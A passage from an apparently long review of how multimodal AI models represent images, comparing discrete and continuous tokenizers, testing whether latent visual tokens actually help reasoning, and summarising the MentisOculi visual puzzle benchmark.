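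Li, Wang and colleagues considered whether UniTok-sem does better because its tokens follow each other in more regular patterns or because each token is more informative. They found no consistent evidence of more regular patterns. Instead, the improvement on captions was concentrated in the names of visible objects, and image tokens were more closely associated with those names. This fits the finding in *VLMs Need Words* that vision-language models compare things better when they can name them.

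Both tokenizers arrange their cells in the same grid, so the more word-like contents of UniTok-sem's tokens don't make the whole representation symbolic. A code that reliably means "part of a dog" carries more information about what is in a cell and may carry less about its exact appearance.

Models using UniTok-sem also predicted ordinary text slightly better than models using UniTok, although the text data were identical. When the researchers stopped training the models to predict image tokens, the gap largely disappeared. The two tasks had apparently competed inside the model, and some image codes interfered with text more than others.

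The best codebook size depended on how the model was evaluated. In a third family of tokenizers, IBQ, the researchers compared codebooks of 1,024, 8,192 and 16,384 entries. Guessing one code in 1,024 is easier than guessing one in 16,384, so they divided each image loss by log₂ *B*, where *B* is the number of entries. By this adjusted loss, the model learned to predict images best with 8,192 entries, but after fine-tuning it did best on the benchmarks with 16,384, perhaps because those tokens kept more detail.

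The study included no continuous tokenizers and no dedicated test of spatial reasoning. It can therefore help explain why one set of discrete codes works better than another, but it can't show whether a model would be better at rotating a shape with continuous vectors.

### Designs that use both kinds of token

Apple's Manzano model (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *MANZANO*) allows a closer comparison because it gets both kinds of token from one vision encoder. It uses continuous vectors to read images and discrete codes to produce them. The language model predicts the codes, and a separate diffusion decoder generates the pixels.

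They compared this hybrid with two alternatives, all using a language model with 1 billion parameters. The "pure-discrete" version used the same encoder but gave the language model discrete codes for reading images as well as generating them. The "dual-encoder" version read images as continuous vectors and generated them with codes from a separate tokenizer. The first three rows show scores for understanding images, and the last three show scores for generating them.

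| Test | Pure-discrete | Dual-encoder | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 63.3 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| Knowledge questions | 62.2 | 63.6 | 66.5 |
| Documents and charts | 62.3 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| GenEval | 77 | 65 | 77 |
| DPG | 80.9 | 66.3 | 79.9 |
| WISE | 35 | 17 | 35 |

Reading images through discrete codes lowered scores by only 1.6 points on general questions but by 11 points on documents and charts, where a single misread digit can make the answer wrong. The hybrid ties with the pure-discrete version on two of the three generation benchmarks and scores a point lower on the third, although Li, Qian and colleagues claim that it beats both alternatives on every task. Similar generation scores are to be expected, since both versions generate images from the same codes.

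The dual-encoder version's poor generation scores are harder to interpret, because either of two differences could have lowered them. Its separate tokenizer worked on smaller images, of 128 by 128 pixels, and its language model had to process two unrelated kinds of visual token.

The 11-point gap is good evidence that quantisation discards useful detail, but not evidence for a different format. Each discrete token is one of about 64,000 codes, or 16 bits, whereas a continuous token is a vector of perhaps 2,048 numbers. The two versions are not informationally equivalent, in Larkin and Simon's terms, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if the discrete tokens carried as much information as the continuous ones.

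One way to narrow the gap is to use several codebook entries for each patch, with more for complicated patches. Chen and colleagues built a tokenizer that does this. Trained on the same data as UniTok, it reconstructed images slightly better (an FID of 0.36, against 0.41) and matched more of them to the right category name (69.8%, against 68.6%). Its output is not strictly discrete, because it sums the chosen entries using continuous weights.

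Developers have not settled on one design. Like Manzano, *Argus-Unified* (2026) gets both discrete and continuous tokens from one encoder. It leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a quantiser and a decoder. *WinTok* (2026) uses pixel tokens for generating images and a separate set of learned tokens for understanding them. *Ming-UniVision* (2025) uses continuous tokens for both jobs, and *OpenVision 3* (2026) describes a general shift towards continuous tokens. But Guo and colleagues use discrete tokens for both, and report that their model matches or beats some leading diffusion models on several image-generation benchmarks. The models compared differ in size and training data, so the result shows only that discrete tokens can be competitive.

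### Which kind of need the comparisons support

Models can read and produce images with discrete tokens, so they don't need continuous tokens for these tasks. But any fixed number of discrete tokens leaves some questions about images unanswerable. If two photographs of receipts with different totals get identical tokens, a model cannot tell them apart. This limit comes from how much information the tokens can hold, which developers can increase by using more tokens or a larger codebook.

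These experiments provide little evidence about whether any task is impossible without a pictorial format, because many of the tokenizers kept a grid, and most of the tokens in the one-dimensional tokenizers, which dropped it, still came to represent particular places in the image.

There is better evidence that continuous tokens make some tasks easier, especially those involving documents and charts, though much of the benefit may come from the extra detail the tokens hold. The strongest evidence that pictorial formats make tasks easier is the improvement from the U-Net. However, that comparison is between a network that combines neighbouring positions and one that has to learn more of those relations, so it doesn't compare a picture with a set of sentences.

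None of these studies included a direct test of format, which would keep the codes the same and change only how the model receives their positions. One version of the training data could present the 256 codes in their usual order. Another could shuffle them differently for each image and put a written label, such as "row 4, column 9", before each code, so that both versions contained the same information. If the model learned more slowly from the second version, even after allowing for its longer sequences, the usual layout would have made the task easier.

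Two models could reach the same benchmark score in different ways, so we can't tell from scores whether a correct explanation of a model has to include a pictorial format. Blanking out tokens in one-dimensional tokenizers is more informative, because someone who knew only that the tokens were an unordered set of discrete codes could not have predicted which part of the image would change.

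## Whether models reason better with images of their own making

A unified multimodal model can produce an image partway through its reasoning, much as people often sketch a problem while they work on it. Drawing each step lowered o3's score on the letter task, but the image generator made mistakes, so this was a poor test of whether drawing helps. Researchers have also trained models to take visual steps when they reason, sometimes without producing an image.

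### Latent visual tokens

Most of the pixels in a picture are irrelevant to the problem it illustrates. To decide whether a jigsaw piece fits, you need its outline but not the exact shade of every point. *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu et al., 2025) therefore introduces Mirage, a method that lets a vision-language model produce latent visual tokens, which are continuous vectors that represent an image without the model generating it.

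At each step, a language model normally converts its final activation vector (its hidden state) into a word, which becomes the next input. With Mirage, the model can output a special token that suspends this conversion. For the next four steps, each hidden state becomes the next input directly. The model then returns to writing words, which can depend on the four vectors.

To teach the model what the vectors should contain, the researchers made a helper image for each training problem, such as a map of a maze with the correct route marked in red arrows. A larger model wrote an explanation that used the helper image partway through. Training then had two stages:

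1. The model encodes the helper image as patch vectors, which are averaged down to four. It learns to produce hidden states that point in the same directions as these four, and to predict the words of the explanation. When it predicts the words after the image, it has the four correct vectors to work from.
2. The model works from its own four vectors, and training no longer compares them with the helper image. Only the words count, so the vectors can change in any way that makes the later words easier to predict.

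For some tasks, a round of reinforcement learning followed, which rewarded correct answers.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples per task and tested it on four spatial benchmarks. The table compares the best version of Mirage with the best version trained to reason or answer in text alone.

| Benchmark and task | Text only | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| VSP, planning a route through a maze | 72% | 76% |
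| VSP, predicting where a series of moves leads | 85% | 89% |
| BLINK-Jigsaw, choosing the missing piece | 87% | 88% |
| SAT, spatial relations in synthetic scenes | 95% | 98% |
| SAT, spatial relations in real scenes | 71% | 72% |
| COMT, geometry | 75% | 77% |

The paper reports a much larger gain of 11 percentage points on route planning, from 47% to 58%, over a model trained to write explanations. That model did far worse than one trained to give only the answer, and the gain over the answer-only model is four points. A smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained more on some tasks, including nine points on real scenes.

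The researchers also gave the model the helper images as input, and after fine-tuning it scored nearly 100% on both maze tasks. This shows that the images contain useful information, but in the route-planning task the red arrows show the correct route, so the model only had to read the answer from the image. To draw those arrows itself, a model would first have to solve the maze.

### Replacing the tokens with noise

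Higher scores don't show that the model uses its latent tokens. Learning to predict features of the helper images might improve the rest of the network, for example, even if the model ignored the tokens when it answered. Replacing the tokens with something meaningless can distinguish these possibilities.

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced Mirage's latent tokens on the maze tasks with random noise that had the same mean and spread. Performance barely changed, except when they set the tokens to values close to zero, which made the fully trained model repeat itself. They also tested Monet, a later method for general questions about images, by replacing all its latent tokens with copies of a single vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two others.

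They then tested whether Monet's latent tokens contained enough information to answer questions without the image. They wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the parts of the images that the tokens were supposed to represent. Monet answered 76.67% correctly with the image, but with only the latent tokens it did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question.

The same researchers replaced each intermediate image in Monet's training data with a written description and trained a model on the result. This model beat Monet by 4.0 points on a test of fine detail in high-resolution images and by 4.9 on a test of complex real-world scenes. Words may be enough for such questions because a model that has found and named a small object often has the answer. We can learn less from this comparison about tasks such as rotation, where the relevant change is hard to describe.

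In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested Monet and three other methods, LVR, LanteRn and ILVR. LVR and LanteRn learn from features of the relevant part of the image. ILVR produces several blocks of latent tokens and learns from a slowly updated copy of itself. The researchers replaced each model's latent tokens with zeros, noise, or features from an unrelated image, or made the model skip them.

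Some replacements greatly reduced accuracy. An early version of Monet, for example, fell from 76% to 41% on one test when its tokens were all set to zero, but it may have done so only because it had never seen such inputs. For every model on both main benchmarks, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within two points of normal, so the models could do about as well without whatever information their tokens contained.

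One explanation would be that the models produce poor tokens but would benefit from good ones. Viveiros and colleagues checked this on VisCoT, a dataset that includes the correct intermediate images:

| Model | Its own tokens | Tokens skipped | Correct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62% | 60% | 63% |
| LVR | 73% | 78% | 77% |
| LanteRn | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Monet | 83% | 83% | 86% |

Even the correct tokens made little difference, and LVR did best with none.

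### Why the models ignore their tokens

Viveiros and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that the intermediate images used in training add almost no information. LVR, LanteRn and Monet learned mainly from VisCoT, whose intermediate images are crops of the original. If the question is about the colour of a cup, the intermediate image is a close-up of the cup. The model already has the whole photograph, and the latent tokens are a compressed version of the close-up, so it loses nothing by ignoring them.

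To test this, the researchers trained one version of LanteRn as usual and another with meaningless placeholders instead of latent tokens. Both scored 79%, even though the first received the correct tokens during the test. Next, they trained a model on photographs with the relevant part hidden, so that only the latent tokens could supply it. With no other source, this model learned to use the tokens, scoring 75% with the correct ones and between 59% and 61% with meaningless ones.

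They then built a more realistic task with shapes like the pieces in Tetris. The model sees a shape and a rotated copy of it, and has to apply the same rotation to a third shape by choosing among four options. For training, the intermediate image demonstrates the rotation, which the model can't simply copy from the input. After training on 4,000 examples, LanteRn had these results on 400 new ones:

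| Latent tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| From a different problem's image | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Placeholders in training and testing | 34% |

Chance accuracy is 25%. The model clearly relied on the tokens here, because accuracy rose to 86% when they were correct, but its own tokens were no more useful than placeholders. The correct tokens came from an image in which much of the rotation was already done, so the results show that the model could use the result of a rotation but could not produce it.

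The second explanation is that the generated tokens collapse, meaning that a model produces nearly the same vectors whatever the problem. Viveiros and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On VisCoT, LanteRn's tokens for different problems had an average similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.60 for the correct tokens. Li and colleagues had found a similar collapse in Mirage, Monet and LVR, and it often grew worse with each successive token. Part of the cause seems to be that each token is the input for the next, so errors accumulate.

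High similarity is weak evidence on its own. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but a later layer could use only the second number, which has opposite values in the two vectors. The correct tokens in the rotation task had an average similarity of 0.90 and still supported 86% accuracy. A better measure is whether a generated token resembles the correct token for its own problem more than those for other problems. In the rotation task, the right match was among the ten most similar only 2.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% expected by chance.

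### Training the tokens to keep visual evidence

Later in 2026, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues tried to repair these faults with a method called ReaLVR, described in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*. They first confirmed the problem in LVR by editing images, for instance by removing an object or changing its colour. The correct answer changed in 81% to 86% of cases, depending on the kind of edit, but LVR changed its answer in only 6% to 13%, and its latent tokens hardly changed.

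The usual final stage of training rewards correct answers but doesn't directly guide the latent tokens. ReaLVR adds this guidance. The model generates its tokens as in normal use, and training moves them towards features of the relevant part of the image and away from features of other images. This training signal is strongest for the tokens that receive more attention from the correct answer than from the model's wrong answers.

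On five benchmarks of visual perception, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.7%, compared with 60.4% for LVR and 62.9% for ILVR. A 235-billion-parameter version beat the original model by 1.2 to 1.9 points on three benchmarks, though it had received extra training.

To see whether the answers depended on the latent tokens, Xiao and colleagues replaced the eight that received the most attention from the answer. These were probably all of them, since ReaLVR normally generates eight. The average probability that ReaLVR gave to the correct answer fell from 0.70 to 0.59, compared with a drop of about 0.04 for LVR. In another test, skipping the tokens lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 points over four benchmarks, while using two instead of eight lowered it by only 0.3.

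ReaLVR is therefore an exception to the earlier findings, but a limited one. Its tokens affect the answer, but most of the support for the answer comes from elsewhere, presumably the original image. The benchmarks also mostly test whether a model can find and recognise details, so they don't show whether ReaLVR's tokens would help it rotate a shape or track a sequence of moves, the tasks where mental images are supposed to be most useful.

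### What format latent tokens can have

Despite their name, latent visual tokens are unlikely to have a pictorial format under some training methods. Mirage averages the features of a whole helper image into four vectors. These could represent at most four broad regions, and the second stage of training doesn't require them to keep doing so.

ReaLVR goes further by giving every latent token in a problem the same target, the average of the vectors for the relevant region. If that region contains a cup beside a plate, the target blends the two. Like any pooled vector, it may still encode which object is on the left, but no part of it represents the left side.

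Viveiros and colleagues describe LVR's targets as averaged features, while Xiao and colleagues describe them as an ordered sequence of vectors from the relevant region. An ordered sequence would preserve the layout during training. But the tokens LVR generates barely change when an edit swaps objects between left and right, so they don't seem to preserve much of the layout.

The 86% in the rotation task isn't conclusive either, because LanteRn also averages its features. Mason and colleagues found that an average over a whole image can still vary smoothly with an object's angle, so the average could help a model choose the right option without a map of the object's shape.

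ReaLVR's latent tokens are not a hidden explanation in words, though they needn't be a picture either. Xiao and colleagues applied the logit lens to 376 of them, and every one decoded to an opening angle bracket, the first character of the marker that ends the latent sequence.

### Five kinds of visual puzzle

Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, compared latent tokens with drawn images and video on puzzles that people would naturally solve by picturing each step. The benchmark, MentisOculi (Latin for "eyes of the mind"), has five tasks:

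- **Form Board:** Choose which of five pieces fill an outline exactly, without turning them.
- **Hinge Folding:** Turn the hinges in a chain of shapes, in steps of 90 degrees, until the chain matches a silhouette.
- **Paper Fold:** Follow a sheet of paper as someone folds it and punches a hole, then choose what it looks like unfolded.
- **Rush Hour:** Slide cars forwards or backwards until the red car can leave a crowded car park.
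- **Sliding Puzzle:** Move the blank square around a scrambled photograph until the picture is restored.

Each task has 30 puzzles at each of five levels, which are numbered by the minimum number of steps in the solution. The cars in Rush Hour are parked at odd angles and positions, so that a model can't easily copy the scene into a grid of letters.

Models that reasoned only in text did poorly on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro did best, followed by GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL. On puzzles other than Form Board, no model except Gemini reliably beat chance, even at level 1. At level 5, every model scored at or below chance. Allowing Gemini and GPT-5.1 to reason at greater length made almost no difference, although GPT-5.1 used 13 times as many tokens on average.

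For Rush Hour, the researchers also trained models to use latent tokens. They used Mirage and a similar method, Latent Sketchpad, with 200 puzzles from each level. Mirage did better than Gemini 3 Pro at levels 2 and 3, which looks like a success for latent tokens. But the researchers also trained a version of each model on the same puzzles without latent tokens:

| Level | Mirage | Mirage, text only | Latent Sketchpad | Latent Sketchpad, text only |
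|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 6.7% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 40.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 150 puzzles, Mirage solved 85 with latent tokens and 88 without, while Latent Sketchpad solved 50 with them and 63 without. The difference for Mirage is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that the latent tokens helped, even though training with them took longer and included the correct intermediate images. Practice on the puzzles seems to explain Mirage's advantage over Gemini.

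Drawn images didn't help either. The versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 that draw a picture after each move generally did worse on Rush Hour than the versions that only write. Two video models, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, had to show the whole solution in a video, and they never beat chance even though the scoring ignored small visual faults. Each Veo attempt cost $3.20, more than 21 times as much as an attempt by the version of Gemini 2.5 that draws.

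### The same car park in coordinates

A model might fail at Rush Hour because it can't plan the moves or because it can't get what it needs from the picture. To find out which, Zeller and colleagues replaced the picture with text giving the exact position, size and angle of every car.

In one of their puzzles, the car park is 10 units wide and 10 long. The red car occupies the strip from *x* = 4.06 to *x* = 4.96 and has to drive straight down to an exit at the bottom. Another car's centre is at (4.51, 6.62), directly in its way. That car is 2 units long and 0.9 wide, and it sits at an angle of 30 degrees. Half its width in the *x* direction is therefore

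1 × cos 30° + 0.45 × sin 30° ≈ 1.09

The car's centre has to move sideways by 0.45 + 1.09 = 1.54 units to clear the strip. The car can move only along its own axis, so it has to travel 1.54 / cos 30°, or about 1.8 units. The solver must then check whether anything would stop the car sooner, and repeat the process for the other cars. Someone looking at the picture can see most of this at a glance.

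When given these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people who saw the picture. The people were five doctoral students, two of them authors of the paper, who had up to 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved more than 60% of the puzzles even at level 5. When given the picture instead, Gemini did only as well as these people would have done if they had stopped after 5 to 10 seconds.

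The cars, rules and solution are the same in both versions, so a model that succeeds with the coordinates can plan the moves. Its failure with the picture must come from extracting the positions or tracking them as the cars move, and better planning would not fix either problem.

The comparison counts against the claim that Rush Hour is impossible without a picture, since exact symbols were enough for these models and worked at least as well as the picture. But it doesn't show that Gemini lacks a pictorial format, since Gemini might have built a map-like state from the coordinates.

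### Supplying the correct pictures

A model that draws its own steps may fail because its drawings are wrong or because it can't use even correct drawings. Zeller and colleagues separated these two causes by supplying oracle images, which show the correct picture after each step.

On Form Board, both drawing versions of Gemini did far better with the oracle images, scoring well above chance and above the versions that only write. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, the oracle images only raised them to the level of the writing versions. On other tasks, the drawing versions still didn't reliably beat chance. The Hinge Folding results are the least certain because Gemini 3 often failed to produce usable drawings, so the comparison with its own images covers only 6 to 15 puzzles at each level.

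These failures are surprising because the oracle images reveal so much of the solution. The last image for a Paper Fold puzzle shows the sheet fully unfolded, so the model only has to find the matching option. In Rush Hour, comparing each image with the next shows which car moved and in which direction. A model that still fails has trouble reading or comparing the images, not just deciding what to do.

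GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which wrote only text in these tests, gained significantly more from the oracle images than the drawing models did. So some models can use correct pictures, and the drawing models' difficulty in doing so may come from how developers trained them. Zeller and colleagues suggest giving the drawing models the other models' ability to interpret images.

The drawing models also sometimes drew a correct solution but gave a wrong written answer. The researchers worked out which moves each sequence of drawings showed and compared them with the moves in the written answer. At level 1, about half of the solved puzzles were solved only in the drawings or only in the text. From level 2 onwards, the text was usually better, as the drawings began to include extra exits and cars that appeared or vanished.

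### Which tasks benefit

The clearest gains come from correct images of something hard to work out from the input, such as a shape after rotation or an outline with the right pieces in place. o3's gains on rotated letters fit this pattern, since ordinary software rotated the images accurately and the model only had to compare them. On Rush Hour, GPT-5.1 had similar software but used it mostly to crop and resize the picture, which didn't help.

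Models have had less success with images they make themselves, especially over several steps. A model that draws each step correctly 90% of the time and never repairs an error will complete five steps correctly only 59% of the time. The real figures are unknown, but this compounding of errors is why a method can look promising on one-step puzzles and fail on longer ones.

Drawn images have had some positive results. The developers of MVoT, an earlier system that draws the state of a maze after each action, trained it on 6,846 examples and reported a score only about two points below Mirage's at predicting where a series of moves leads. When Yang and colleagues trained MVoT on 1,000 examples, it scored only 61%. More training on a specific kind of picture may make drawing reliable enough to be useful, at least for simple mazes. Zeller and colleagues also cite work by Wiedemer and others (2025)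 in which video models solved some reasoning tasks by changing the pixels of the input image directly.

For questions about details in a photograph, the most useful image is often a closer view of part of the photograph. In *ADAPTIVE LOOK, FLEXIBLE THOUGHT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce discrete visual tokens for images that it would otherwise have made with software, for example by cropping or zooming. They report accuracy competitive with models that run such software, at 1.7 to 3.6 times the speed. They used dataset type and keywords to classify questions as perception or reasoning, then rewarded the model for using visual tokens on the first kind and words on the second. The model's behaviour therefore isn't independent evidence that visual tokens suit perception better.

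Newer models may do better at all of this. The models that Zeller and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6 Astra has since done well on the spatial puzzles in *Visual Cipher Bench*. But it could run programs on that test, so we can't tell from its score whether drawing its own pictures would have helped. A fair test would give one model the same puzzles with text alone, with its own drawings, and with correct drawings, as MentisOculi does.
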